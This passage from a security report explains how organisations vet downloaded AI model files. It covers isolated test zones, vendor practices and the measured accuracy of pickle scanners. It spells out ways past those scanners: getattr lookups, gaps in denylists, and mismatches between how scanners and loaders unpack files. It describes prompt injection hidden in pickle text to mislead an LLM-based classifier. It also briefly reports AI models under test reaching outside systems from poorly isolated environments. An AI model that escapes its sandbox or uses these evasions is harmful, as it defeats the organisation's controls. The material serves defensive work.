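The zone is useful even if the trial load reveals nothing. If a stealer runs there and the tracer misses it, it finds no passwords and couldn't send them out if it did. A reverse shell can't reach the attacker's server. If the malware installs a scheduled task to restart itself later, that task is deleted along with the virtual machine. An engineer who opened the same file on an office laptop would have none of these protections.

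Malware that hides from the zone by staying inactive in every virtual machine will also stay inactive in production if production runs in virtual machines with similar restrictions. To avoid this, the attacker has to find some difference between the zone and production. The organisation can reduce the number of differences but can't remove them all, since production has real users and usually some network access.

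These protections depend on the zone being as isolated as the organisation believes. AI companies disclosed in 2026 that models under test had reached outside systems from misconfigured or poorly isolated environments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* mentions the best-known case, in which OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face. In the same article, Jeremy Powell, head of security at the software company Sumo Logic, says the defences that mattered were control of outgoing traffic, separation of networks and careful handling of credentials. An organisation can check these directly before it trusts the zone by loading a harmless test file that looks for credentials, tries to read internal data, and tries to reach a neighbouring machine and an outside address. All four attempts should fail, and the last two should appear in the logs.

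### Documented practice and the cost in delay

Few organisations publish how they vet imported models. Oxford's checklist is the clearest example from a large institution that uses models without selling a scanner. It applies before anyone uses an open-source model with university data, connects it to internal systems or builds it into a work process. Besides the isolated first test, it asks staff to:

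- verify that the publisher is real and has a traceable history;
- compare checksums with the original source;
- prefer Safetensors, and avoid pickle formats outside a sandbox;
- scan the files before loading them, and treat weights as untrusted code.

The order is the same as in the eight steps above, without the proxy and the registry. The checklist shows what the university asks for, but not how often people do it.

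Microsoft is a larger-scale example because it offers other developers' models to its cloud customers. Microsoft's page about Azure AI Foundry, its platform for AI models, says that models run in virtual machines and that the company does not assume anything running on Azure is safe. Microsoft scans its "highest-visibility models" for embedded malware and known vulnerabilities before release. Its paper *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also says that the malware scanning is for high-visibility models, and treats backdoors in the weights as a separate problem.

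This arrangement has two limits for customers. The virtual machine protects Microsoft's infrastructure from the model, but the model can reach anything the customer puts in the same machine. Being listed in the catalogue also doesn't mean that a model has been scanned. In *When Open-Sourced models in Azure AI Foundry model catalog*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Microsoft employee Ng (2025) noted that a widely used Hugging Face model in the catalogue had not been scanned and asked whether it was safe. Customers who take a less prominent model from such a catalogue still need their own secure development zone.

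Published figures on delay are scarce, and the most precise come from the RE-MOAT tests. On a laptop, preparation added between 0.1 and 2.3 seconds to each run, and tracing added at most a few seconds more. Tracing adds more time when a bigger model loads, but that time is a smaller share of the total. Automated checks therefore add little delay except for the largest models.

Human review takes much longer. Digregorio and colleagues estimate that an experienced analyst needs between 10 minutes and 3 hours to decide whether a previously unseen action is harmless, and one to two working days to add support for a new framework. If alarms are as rare as in the two surveys, a company that imports 100 models a year would have to investigate about one of them. Reading custom code, testing for a specific use and waiting for an approver probably take more time than that, but nobody seems to have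 measured them. A deliberate waiting period for new models, such as a month, would add more delay than everything else.

Delay also creates a security risk. If the official route takes weeks, a data scientist with a deadline may download the model at home or on a machine that the proxy doesn't cover. Blocking the hub for everyone, as HiddenLayer advises, prevents some of these downloads. A short queue for ordinary cases, such as Safetensors weights from the original developer with no custom code, would give people less reason to avoid the official route.

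## How static scanners reach a verdict

A static scanner reads a model file without executing it. Unlike a trial load, it can therefore find a payload set to run only on a certain date or on a Windows laptop as easily as one that runs immediately. The hard part is working out from the file's instructions what they would do, and whether an honest publisher could have had a reason to include them. The agencies recommended AI-specific scanners for this but didn't explain why organisations' existing security software isn't enough.

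### Why ordinary security software finds little in a model file

Antivirus programs mainly look for signatures, which are byte patterns from previously analysed malware. A Windows trojan contains many bytes that can serve as a signature, but a malicious pickle may contain only the name of a standard Python function and a line of text that the attacker can freely reword.

Hugging Face employee mcpotato keeps a public set of test files, *42-eicar-street*, that includes a 66-byte pickle called `danger.dat`. The pickle imports `eval`, a function that runs text as code. In May 2024 the file's page on the hub showed the label "No virus" beside a list of its imports, whose only entry was `builtins.eval`. By April 2025 the file had not changed, but its label was "Unsafe".

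Antivirus makers can add rules for pickle, and at least one has. Cisco has announced that ClamAV, the open-source antivirus program it develops, now detects deserialization risks in common model files such as `.pt` and `.pkl`, and that version 1.5 recognises model files so that it can apply rules specific to them. Hugging Face, which runs ClamAV on uploads, states in its documentation that the program doesn't cover pickle exploits, but that is probably out of date. It is therefore useful to ask a vendor whether its product reads pickle instructions, whatever the product is called.

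Dependency checkers compare the names and versions of a project's libraries with registers of known vulnerabilities. A weight file isn't a library, so it has no entry there. Socket, a company that scans software packages, uses two separate tools for Hugging Face. Its package scanner checks metadata and program code for malware, deceptively similar names and leaked passwords, while its model scanner opens files in formats such as PyTorch, Keras and GGUF. An organisation with only a package scanner would check a repository's custom code but not the pickle file next to it.

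### From a model file to a list of names

Most AI-specific scanners treat pickles in roughly the same way:

1. They find the pickles. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* explains that its scanner identifies a file's type by its extension and by the values at the start of the file. For a PyTorch archive, a scanner then has to unpack the ZIP and locate `data.pkl`.
2. They disassemble each pickle into its opcodes. Hugging Face does this with the `genops` function of Python's `pickletools`.
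3. They list the globals that the pickle imports. For STACK_GLOBAL, this means looking back for the name among the earlier opcodes.
4. They apply a policy, which turns the list into a verdict.

A mistake in the first step makes the rest of the scan unreliable. Each library has its own rules for packing pickles into archives and compressed files, and most scanners reimplement those rules instead of using the library. Qin and colleagues explain that wherever the reimplementation differs from the library, a loader can execute a pickle that the scanner never opened.

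The third step discards information. Of the two small example pickles from earlier, one yields the list `collections.OrderedDict` and the other yields `builtins.print`. The second list omits both the word "hello" and the fact that the file calls `print`. If the function were `eval`, the list would be the same whether the text passed to it was a sum or a program that steals passwords.

A policy based on such a list can therefore show only whether a file is unsafe, not whether it is malicious. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of three scanners, points out that a warning about what a file could do can be useful even when the file is harmless. But an organisation that rejects every file with a warning is treating every file that could do harm as malicious.

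### One function with two uses

The clearest case is `getattr`, a built-in Python function that takes an object and a name and returns the part of the object with that name. YOLO, a family of models that find objects in images, often depends on it. The last layer of a YOLO network, called Detect, does its calculations in a method named `forward`. Pickle can't store a method, so the file contains an instruction to rebuild the layer and look up `forward` in it with `getattr`.

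An attacker can use the same lookup to reach a dangerous function without importing it by name. In the table, *a*, *b* and *c* are intermediate results.

| Step | A YOLO model | An attacker's file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* = import `getattr` | *a* = import `getattr` |
| 2 | *b* = the rebuilt Detect layer | *b* = an object from an ordinary library |
| 3 | *c* = *a*(*b*, "forward") | *c* = *a*(*b*, the name of a function that runs commands) |
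| 4 | Store *c* in the model | Call *c* with the attacker's command |

The dangerous name in step 3 is ordinary text, like a layer's label, so it doesn't appear in the list of globals. `getattr` appears in both files' lists, so no policy based on that name alone can classify both files correctly. A policy that flags `getattr` wrongly rejects the YOLO model, and one that allows it lets step 3 of the attack through.

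The scanner may still distinguish the two by other names on its list. For example, its makers may have listed the source of the attacker's object in step 2 as dangerous. But if the scanner is open source, the attacker can read the list and look for an object that isn't on it.

### ModelScan: names that raise an alarm

ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, primarily uses a denylist and raises an alarm when a file contains any global on the list. Besides pickle, it reads H5, a format that Keras uses, and TensorFlow's SavedModel, according to Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks*. Teams should always turn on the `--show-skipped` option, which displays the files that the scanner skipped, because those files have no verdict.

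`getattr` is on the denylist, so ModelScan flags the YOLO model and would flag the attacker's file too. For the YOLO model, ModelScan lists the import and labels it dangerous, but doesn't show what the file looks up with `getattr`. The user has to disassemble the file by hand to find out.

A denylist is also safe only if it includes every dangerous function, and Python and its libraries contain thousands of functions. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes a test in which the company uploaded a malicious pickle to Hugging Face and none of the hub's scanners detected it. The file imported a function that fetches an attacker-controlled model from the internet in place of the original. Trail of Bits did not publish the function's name.

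### Fickling: names that do not

Fickling, made by Trail of Bits, uses an allowlist *A* instead of a denylist. It raises an alarm when *G* contains any name outside *A*. The allowlist doesn't need updating when a new dangerous function is discovered, because that function was never permitted.

Fickling also reads the file differently, translating the pickle into a syntax tree (a structured outline of code) for an equivalent Python program. From this, an analyst can see the arguments passed to each function, which ModelScan doesn't report. For a large model, however, the few relevant lines can be buried among thousands that rebuild ordinary tensors. Fickling's verdict still depends mainly on the names.

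The shorter an allowlist is, the more harmless models it rejects. According to Qin and colleagues, Fickling's default list permits only a few built-in names, such as `set` and `bool`. Nearly every real model imports something from PyTorch or another library, so the policy rejects the YOLO model, the attacker's file, and most models that don't use `getattr` at all. An alarm therefore does little to distinguish malicious models from harmless ones.

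In 2025 Trail of Bits added a longer allowlist for machine learning, built from the imports in 3,000 pickle files. The list prevents many false alarms, but it doesn't settle how to treat `getattr`. Harmless models often use this function, so blocking it would flag them, while permitting it would let attackers use it too.

### PickleScan: a third answer for unknown names

PickleScan, the open-source tool that Hugging Face uses, labels a global dangerous if it's on a denylist, harmless if it's on an allowlist, and suspicious if it's on neither.

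The middle category, "suspicious", leaves the decision to the operator. PickleScan works as a denylist if the operator ignores suspicious names, and as an allowlist if the operator stops at every one. *PYSEC 2026 1790*, an OSV advisory, shows the risk of ignoring them. PickleScan rated `pty.spawn`, a function that starts another program, as suspicious, so a file that used it could pass. The suggested fix was to add the function to the denylist.

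Averlon's *GHSA-g38g-8gr9-h9xp* reproduces another advisory about the same weakness. It lists several Python standard library modules that can run code but were missing from the denylist, and proposes adding them. It also calls the denylist approach "fundamentally flawed" because people can find new dangerous functions faster than the maintainers can block them. It recommends treating every unknown global as dangerous instead. The criticism of the denylist is right, but this change would make PickleScan much more like Fickling, with a longer allowlist to maintain.

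The third category makes no difference for `getattr`, because PickleScan has it on the denylist and flags both files. A list also needs both names for the module that contains it, since older pickle versions use Python 2's `__builtin__` and newer ones use `builtins`.

### ModelAudit and the inspection of the whole file

ModelAudit, another open-source scanner, inspects more of a file than its imports. When Lan and colleagues at eBay tested it on files that included ten deliberately damaged pickles, it finished analyzing all ten, while ModelScan finished none. The researchers had to set these ten results aside because they concerned something other than malicious code. A team that uses a broad scanner needs to make the same distinction, since a long list of defects isn't evidence of an attack and a malicious file can be well formed.

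Lan and colleagues did not test a YOLO model, but ModelAudit raised security warnings about harmless files that rebuild custom objects, so it would probably also flag a `getattr` call. Scanning more of the file helps detect other attacks, such as a program hidden after the last tensor, but it doesn't reveal the purpose of a particular function call.

JFrog's commercial scanner examines the code in more depth. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page says that code inside model weights "is not always malicious" and that JFrog's tool analyses it for signs of malicious use. According to JFrog, the tool decompiles the code, turning it back into readable form, and traces how data moves through it. In principle, this could distinguish the two uses of `getattr`, because the analysis would include the text in step 3. JFrog's description is a sales announcement and doesn't mention this case.

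### DITTO: what the file does with the name

Qin and colleagues designed DITTO to examine what happens after an import. It works in four steps:

1. DITTO starts the library's own loader. It chooses one of six loading functions from the file's extension, or the user specifies one. The library unpacks the file as it normally would. When it is about to pass a pickle to Python's pickle machine, DITTO intercepts the pickle. It therefore examines the same pickles that a real load would execute, without having to imitate the packaging rules.
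2. DITTO emulates the pickle machine. Opcodes that only handle numbers, text and containers work as usual. For an opcode that would import, call or alter something sensitive, DITTO puts a placeholder on the stack and records which operation would have produced it, and from what. Nothing sensitive runs. PyTorch's list of permitted globals determines which imports need a closer look, but a name outside the list doesn't count against the model by itself.
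3. DITTO discards most of the record. It begins with the sensitive operations and any imports that it couldn't resolve, adds everything they depend on, then everything those depend on, until there is nothing left to add. The rest is routine rebuilding.
4. A language model classifies the remainder. Its instructions say that a harmless model should run functions only to load its structure and weights. It first has to describe how the file uses each import, and then gives a verdict of "likely benign" or "likely malicious" with reasons.

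The third step reduces the average record from 2,995 entries to 404. In one malicious model, it reduced 258 entries to two that a person could check in a minute: the import of `eval` and the call that passes it a string of code.

The placeholders also help with the EXT opcodes, whose lookup table an attacker can alter from within the same file. DITTO tracks the change and leaves the import unresolved, so the record includes both the alteration and the later call.

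The YOLO model's record contains the Detect layer and the word "forward", but no later call that reaches the disk, the network or another program. Qin and colleagues report that DITTO classified the model as benign, though ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling had flagged it. They give a second harmless use of `getattr`, in a model that looks up fixed settings such as how many steps to run between saves. The attacker's file would have a fourth step that calls whatever `getattr` returned, and the verdict should depend on that call.

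### What the language model adds to the risk

The attacker writes part of what DITTO's language model reads, because a pickle can contain any text. That text can include an instruction to treat the following operations as harmless, an attack known as prompt injection. Qin and colleagues tried this once, in a record of more than 800 entries. They placed a note before a command, claiming that the command was part of PyTorch's normal start-up, and the language model still classified the file correctly. They call the test preliminary and accept that a more sophisticated attempt could succeed. Because DITTO's code is public and its default language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, has open weights, an attacker can practise against the same combination as often as they like.

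A language model's verdict can also contradict its written reasoning. When Qin and colleagues reviewed 20 false alarms, they found 7 in which the reasoning described a harmless model but the verdict was "likely malicious". Such false alarms waste an analyst's time. The opposite error would let an attack through, and replacing DITTO's default language model with a different one did cause it to pass some malicious test files.

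Qin and colleagues answer that a person can check the verdict against the shortened record, which doesn't depend on the language model. This is an advantage over a bare warning, but hardly anyone will read the record if DITTO has called the model benign. A cautious organisation could have someone read every record that contains a call to a function outside the permitted list, using the language model's text as an aid.

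By default, DITTO sends its record to a language model on an outside service, which a secure development zone's network block prevents. The organisation can run the first three steps in the zone and pass the resulting text out for classification, or install a language model inside. The text is small, about 96 kilobytes on average. In the first step, a real library processes the untrusted file, so the file could trigger a bug in that library during the scan. Qin and colleagues assume the framework is trustworthy, which is reasonable for their purpose, but that assumption is a reason to run DITTO only in isolation.

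### What Hugging Face runs on uploads

Many people rely on a scanner without installing one, through the labels on Hugging Face. The company combines several checks:

- ClamAV scans every file at each commit, meaning each time a publisher saves a change, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* page. This is the scan with the 2-gigabyte limit.
- Hugging Face's own pickle scan lists the imports of each pickle file, displays the list beside the file and highlights suspicious names.
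- Protect AI's Guardian scans all public model repositories whenever their publishers upload files. mcpotato and sean-pai, in *Hugging Face Teams Up with Protect AI*, say that it covers Keras Lambda layers as well as pickle.
- JFrog's scanner analyses code in model files.
- VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus engines on a file, has supplied results since October 2025.

The hub's five sources of results overlap. VirusTotal (2025) announced that it was adding support for PickleScan and ModelScan, and it already runs ClamAV as one of its engines. When two of the hub's results agree, both may be based on the same list of names.

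Hugging Face says that its scan is "not 100% foolproof", that it maintains the lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis, and that users are responsible for checking whether a file is safe.

### What the labels mean

A file on the hub can have one of three labels or none. The table shows the hub's labels for the 8,859 pickle files in Qin and colleagues' survey that had a scan result.

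| Label | Files | Share | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 | 65.9% | Every import is on the list of safe names |
| Caution | 2,998 | 33.8% | At least one import is on neither list |
| Unsafe | 21 | 0.2% | At least one import is on the list of dangerous names |

The last column is an inference from PickleScan's three categories. Hugging Face's documentation of the scan mentions safe and unsafe imports but doesn't define "caution", and its *Interface* page for programmers specifies only that a file's security status is text. An earlier label supports the inference. In October 2024 the hub still used PickleScan's own term, "Suspicious", for example on a training file in aoiferyan's repository *test_kfold_split_dont_reference3*.

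A missing label doesn't mean that a file passed. Hugging Face explains that the scan may be waiting, running or broken.

Qin and colleagues disassembled the 21 "unsafe" files by hand and judged all of them harmless. Most were fine-tuned YOLO models that used `getattr` for ordinary purposes. The most popular file, from the publisher boltzgen, had about 600,000 downloads a month, so the label evidently doesn't stop people from downloading it. Many of them may never have seen the label, because a program that downloads a model doesn't display the model's web page.

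The "unsafe" label may be right much more often among obscure uploads than in this sample, which contained only popular repositories. Hugging Face would probably have removed a popular model that really was malicious. For the popular models that organisations mostly want, though, the label in effect showed only that the scanner had found `getattr` or one of a few other names.

A "caution" label is harder to act on. An organisation that accepted only "safe" files would reject a third of this sample, but accepting "caution" files too could let in harmful imports that the lists don't cover. Qin and colleagues did not inspect the 2,998 files in this group, so the number of harmful ones is unknown. Reviewers can still use the label to decide which files to open first, and the import list beside each file is usually short enough to read.

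In *llmguard*, Tuathe lists the contents of a folder that holds a text classifier. The weights, stored in Safetensors, are labelled "Safe", but a 5-kilobyte file, `training_args.bin`, is labelled "Unsafe" and has ten imports. These include `getattr` and several classes of fixed training settings, the same classes that Qin and colleagues saw `getattr` look up in a harmless model. The imports therefore probably have an innocent explanation, but only the opcodes could confirm it. A user who wants only the classifier can delete the file without checking, because it records how the model was trained.

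Publishers have little recourse when a label is wrong. In the forum thread *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, a member of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer security response centre, asked how to report what they were fairly sure was a false alarm on CIRCL's own models. The person who replied didn't know the procedure either, and quoted Hugging Face's disclaimer, which includes an address for complaints.

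## How accurate scanners are, and what they miss

Three research teams published measurements of model scanners between July and October 2026, and their results for the same tools differ widely. For example, PickleScan's false-positive rate is about 25% in one test and zero in another. Much of the difference arises because the teams counted different things.

### What the rates measure

A scanner can flag a file, pass it or fail to reach a verdict. Researchers summarise the results with four rates:

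- Coverage is the share of all files on which the scanner reaches a verdict.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless files that it flags.
- The false-negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of malicious files that it passes.
- Precision is the share of flagged files that really are malicious.

Researchers usually calculate the last three from files with a verdict only, which can make a scanner look better than it is. Qin and colleagues, who developed DITTO, tested ModelScan on 1,051 pickle-based models, 92 of them malicious. Their published rates imply these counts:

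| | Flagged | Passed | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 malicious files | 76 | 7 | 9 |
| 959 harmless files | 37 | 713 | 209 |

ModelScan gave a verdict on 833 of 1,051 files (79.3%). It wrongly flagged 37 of the 750 safe files (4.9%) and missed 7 of the 83 malicious ones (8.4%). Of the 113 files it flagged, 76 were malicious (67%). The miss rate excludes nine malicious files that received no verdict. If an organisation let files without a verdict through, 16 of the 92 malicious files (17%) would get past the scanner, about twice the published miss rate.

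Papers often combine precision *P* and recall *R* (the share of malicious files that the scanner catches) into a single score, F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), which is 1 for a perfect scanner. ModelScan's F1 here is 0.776. The score also leaves out files without a verdict.

### DITTO and its rivals on real models

Qin and colleagues first ran a smaller test to find weaknesses in existing scanners. They used 685 pickle files from popular Hugging Face repositories that had no valid scan result on the hub, the 21 harmless files that the hub had labelled "unsafe", and nine attack files they had made. They disassembled the 706 files from the hub and found nothing malicious.

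PickleScan flagged 177 of the 697 harmless files it could scan (25.4%), and Fickling flagged 99.6% of the harmless files it scanned. ModelScan's false-positive rate was 4.2%, but it returned a result for only 69.8% of the files.

The choice of files affected these figures. The 21 "unsafe" files were in the test because Hugging Face's copy of PickleScan had already flagged them, so they were almost certain to add to PickleScan's false positives. Without them, its false-positive rate was 22.8%. All of ModelScan's false positives came from those 21 files.

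Some of the totals also use the wrong denominator. The breakdown by source suggests that PickleScan's 177 and 697 both include two attack files, and leaving these out gives 25.2%. ModelScan missed both of the malicious files it scanned, but its total miss rate is listed as 0.4% because the two misses were divided by all 499 files scanned.

For the main test, the researchers added 336 files from the dataset that Kellas and colleagues built for PickleBall, and called the combined set PickleBench.

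| Scanner | Coverage | False-positive rate | Miss rate | F1 | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.776 | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.382 | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.147 | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 0.966 | 4.21 |

DITTO's figures are averages over three runs, because its language model's output can vary. It caught all 92 malicious files in every run and flagged about seven harmless ones. It was roughly 20 times slower than the other scanners, but could still scan 10,000 files of this kind in about 12 hours.

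DITTO's developers tested the tool themselves, and nobody has yet published an independent test. It found all 92 malicious files, but it could still miss about 3% of attacks like those in the test set, and the result doesn't show how often it would miss other kinds. Most of the malicious files came from earlier studies, so the developers could study these attacks while designing DITTO.

The result also depends on the language model. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of the default, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, whereas with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no mistakes. The 24 were mostly demonstrations, such as files that run a command to print a message. The same method could just as easily run a harmful command, and an attacker may well test it with a printed message first, though one can defend calling such a file harmless.

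Shortening the record before the language model reads it improved accuracy as well as reducing cost. With the full record, false alarms rose from 7 to 50, and DITTO failed to finish on eight files. Of the 20 false alarms in the three normal runs, 13 occurred because the record held too little information to show that the file was harmless. The other seven were the contradictory verdicts described earlier.

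Qin and colleagues also found a mislabeled file in the PickleBall collection. It was a text classifier listed as malicious, but they inspected it, ran it in a sandbox and found it harmless. With only 92 malicious files in a test, each wrong label changes the miss rate by about one percentage point.

### Whether "suspicious" counts as an alarm

PickleScan gives each import one of three verdicts, so calculating a false-positive rate requires deciding whether "suspicious" counts as an alarm. Qin and colleagues apparently count it as one, because they credit PickleScan with catching two attacks that it flagged only for an unknown import, which it rates "suspicious".

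In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) tested scanners on 3,000 malicious files designed to evade them and 3,000 harmless files. PickleScan and ModelScan flagged none of the files, while Fickling flagged all the malicious ones and 2,834 of the harmless ones. Their test set is also called PickleBench, but it is separate from Qin and colleagues' set.

PickleScan's false-positive rate of zero probably means that the researchers counted only "dangerous" verdicts. In the survey of 8,859 popular pickle files, the hub labelled 0.2% "unsafe", but 34% either "unsafe" or "caution". PickleScan's false-positive rate therefore depends on whether the operator also stops at suspicious names.

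### The eBay study: being right and reaching a verdict

Lan and colleagues compared ModelScan, ModelAudit and Fickling on 170 test files they had generated. They grouped the files into 145 families so that renamed copies of one file would not count as separate results. Seventy families were malicious, 65 were harmless, and 10 were damaged files with no label. The table shows the results for the 135 labelled families.

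| Scanner | Malicious: caught | Malicious: no verdict | Harmless: flagged | Harmless: passed | Harmless: no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 22 | 48 | 0 | 45 | 20 |
| ModelAudit | 70 | 0 | 60 | 5 | 0 |
| Fickling | 60 | 10 | 50 | 0 | 15 |

ModelScan was right every time it reached a verdict, so its precision, recall and F1 were all perfect. But it reached a verdict on only 67 of the 135 families and left more than two-thirds of the malicious families undecided. Time limits probably don't explain this, since ModelScan was allowed 60 seconds per file and 95% of its runs ended within about 16.

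ModelAudit flagged every malicious family, but it also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones. Fickling reported 25 families as outside its scope and flagged all the others, so in this test its alarms did not distinguish malicious files from harmless ones.

Lan and colleagues attribute all these false alarms to harmless files that rebuilt custom objects using a mechanism that could also run harmful code. The scanners correctly warned about this capability, but the warnings counted as false positives because Lan and colleagues had labelled each file by what it actually did.

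The labels Lan and colleagues chose suit an organisation that wants to know whether it can use a particular model. For an organisation that refuses every file that can call arbitrary functions, most of the 60 alarms would be correct. Lan and colleagues don't report how the scanners would score if files were labelled only by whether they can call such functions.

Using more scanners doesn't help if a single alarm is enough to reject a model. Adding ModelScan and Fickling to ModelAudit left the totals at 70 malicious families caught and 60 harmless ones flagged. The published results imply that accepting ModelScan's verdict whenever it gives one, and using ModelAudit only for the rest, would still catch all 70 malicious families but flag only 20 harmless ones. However, this approach relies on ModelScan's clean verdicts, and ModelScan passed seven malicious files in Qin and colleagues' test.

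The study can't predict error rates on real models, because all the files are synthetic, about half are malicious, and none comes from an attacker who was trying to evade these tools. But it shows that a scanner can get a perfect F1 score while giving a verdict on only half the files. Anyone comparing scanners should therefore ask first about coverage, the share of files that get a verdict.

### Missing names

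Scanners miss attacks for a few kinds of reasons, the most familiar being an incomplete denylist. For example, the security company Sonatype reported that PickleScan before version 0.0.21 did not list `pip`, Python's package installer, as unsafe. A model could have used it to install a malicious package while loading. The denylist also lacked `pty.spawn`, mentioned earlier, until version 0.0.33 in December 2025, according to GitLab's *Picklescan Bypasses Unsafe Globals Check using pty.spawn* (2025).

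A scanner can also misclassify an import when its list of dangerous modules includes the parent package. JFrog's *PickleScan Unsafe Globals Check Bypass via Submodule Imports* (2025) explains that PickleScan compared module names exactly, so an entry for a package did not cover the smaller modules inside it, which have longer names. PickleScan therefore labeled these imports "suspicious" instead of "dangerous".

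JFrog, which sells its own scanner, still defends denylists if a research team maintains them. It argues that strict allowlists slow development and lead people to switch off security controls. But more gaps in PickleScan's denylist have emerged since. AhnLab's *Picklescan Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-53873)* describes one that affects all versions before 1.0.4.

### Scanners and loaders that read a file differently

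Even a complete list doesn't help when the scanner and the loader unpack a file differently. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes two such differences between PickleScan and PyTorch:

- PickleScan chose how to read a file by its extension, while PyTorch looks at the contents. A malicious pickle with a misleading extension therefore made the scan fail, but PyTorch still loaded it (CVE-2025-10155).
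- PickleScan stopped when a checksum inside a ZIP archive was wrong. PyTorch doesn't verify these checksums, so it could load the same archive without complaint (CVE-2025-10156).

PickleScan had a similar flaw earlier. Version 0.0.23 fixed a problem with ZIP archives that crashed the scanner but not PyTorch, according to a copy of the change log kept by Safety CLI, a tool that checks software dependencies.

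Other scanners have the same weakness. Seven of the attack files in Qin and colleagues' test were pickles in packaging that PyTorch or joblib can open, and ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling scanned none of them. Lan and colleagues did find that renaming malicious files never changed a verdict, but they made only 15 comparisons and did not include PickleScan.

DITTO avoids the problem by letting the library unpack the file. With any other scanner, an organisation can refuse files with unusual packaging. Current PyTorch saves models as standard archives with correct checksums, so a broken archive is a reason to ask the publisher for a new copy.

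Scanners can also make mistakes on formats other than pickle. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), an earlier paper by Digregorio and colleagues, reports tests of several scanners on attack files for Keras and skops, a library for sharing models made with scikit-learn. JFrog's scanner labelled two of the skops files "not a model". It correctly flagged malicious Keras Lambda layers but also called harmless ones "Unsafe", although JFrog advertises that the tool looks for signs of malicious use. Protect AI's scanner also flagged harmless Lambda layers.

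### Unfinished scans that look clean

When a scan stops with an error, the scanner reports no dangerous imports, so the organisation's software will let the file through if it only counts those imports. Labels such as "not a model" can have the same effect, because they suggest the file needs no further checks.

JFrog's *PickleScan Bypass via File Extension Mismatch* (2025) describes a file extension flaw in PickleScan. PickleScan returned an error when its PyTorch method failed and did not try an ordinary pickle scan. The error was visible, but systems that ignored it or treated it as temporary were at risk.

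In the eBay results, ModelScan missed none of the malicious families on which it reached a verdict, but it did not finish scanning 48 of the 70. An organisation that treated unfinished scans as passes would have let through 69% of the malicious families.

JFrog recommends removing any model whose scan fails for any reason. How many models an organisation would lose under this rule depends on the scanner. In Qin and colleagues' main test, PickleScan returned no verdict on 1.7% of files and Fickling on 1.1%, so an organisation could refuse all of these without losing much. With ModelScan, it would lose a fifth of the files in that test and half of the labelled families in the eBay test, so a second scanner or a manual review makes more sense.

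A scanner can also miss malicious behaviour in a file that it has read correctly. ModelScan finished analysing the two attacks that alter pickle's table of numbered globals, but flagged neither. Fickling crashed on the same two files because of an error in the code that reads them, which at least gave the operator a reason to inspect them.

### Flaws in the scanner itself

A scanner opens untrusted files, so attackers can look for bugs in it as they would in a loader. PickleScan has the longest public record of such bugs. *mmaitre314 picklescan Vulnerabilities*, a page by RadicalNotion.AI, reports 58 entries in the public vulnerability register since 2025, 54 of which have public exploit code.

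The count is a less reliable measure of PickleScan's quality than it seems, because separate entries can each cover a single missing name, and researchers have an obvious reason to examine the tool that Hugging Face uses. ModelScan has fewer users, which gives researchers less reason to examine it, and it missed attacks that PickleScan caught.

None of the 58 flaws appears in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. That is mildly reassuring, but people are less likely to notice and report an attack that gets past a scanner.

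JFrog reported the three flaws it found to PickleScan's maintainers on 29 June 2025 and says that version 0.0.31 fixed them on 2 September. *picklescan vulnerabilities*, a list kept by the software security company Snyk, dates that release to 8 September, about ten weeks after JFrog's report. The official record of the extension flaw, NIST's *CVE-2025-10155* (2025), appeared on 17 September, so users who updated promptly were protected before it was public.

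They were not protected for long against everything else. Snyk's list shows how many high-severity flaws were known in each version at the time of its last update:

| PickleScan version | Released | Known high-severity flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0.30 | 26 August 2025 | 12 |
| 0.0.31 | 8 September 2025 | 8 |
| 0.0.32 | 14 November 2025 | 8 |
| 0.0.33 | 26 December 2025 | 3 |
| 0.0.34 | 27 December 2025 | 1 |
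| 0.0.35 | 7 January 2026 | 0 |
| 1.0.0 | 9 January 2026 | 0 |

Version 0.0.31, which JFrog told users to install, turned out to have eight serious flaws of its own. The count for version 1.0.0 is zero only because nobody had reported a serious flaw in it yet, since the later gap that AhnLab describes affects that version too.

An organisation should therefore rescan its stored models after each scanner update. A model that passed in August 2025 was checked by a scanner with a dozen serious flaws. Rescanning is quick, since PickleScan takes about a fifth of a second per file.

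### What an alarm is worth when malicious files are rare

Precision depends on how common malicious files are, as well as on the scanner. If a share *p* of files is malicious, and the scanner has recall *R* and false-positive rate *f*, then:

precision = *pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose an organisation scans 10,000 files, of which 10 are malicious, and the scanner catches all 10. At PickleScan's false-positive rate of 25.4%, the scanner would also flag about 2,537 of the 9,990 harmless files, compared with about 70 at DITTO's rate of 0.7%.

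| False-positive rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.4% | 2,537 | 10 | 0.4% |
| 0.7% | 70 | 10 | 12.5% |

DITTO's precision on PickleBench was about 93%, far above the 12.5% in this example, although the false-positive rate is the same. Precision is lower here because only one file in 1,000 is malicious, compared with one in 11 in the test set. A precision or F1 score from a test set with many malicious files is therefore a poor guide to how trustworthy an alarm will be in practice.

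An estimate of one malicious file in 1,000 is probably too high for most organisations. RE-MOAT's survey of PyTorch and Keras files found about one in 3,400. At that rate, 4% of the better scanner's alarms would be real, compared with about 0.1% of the worse one's.

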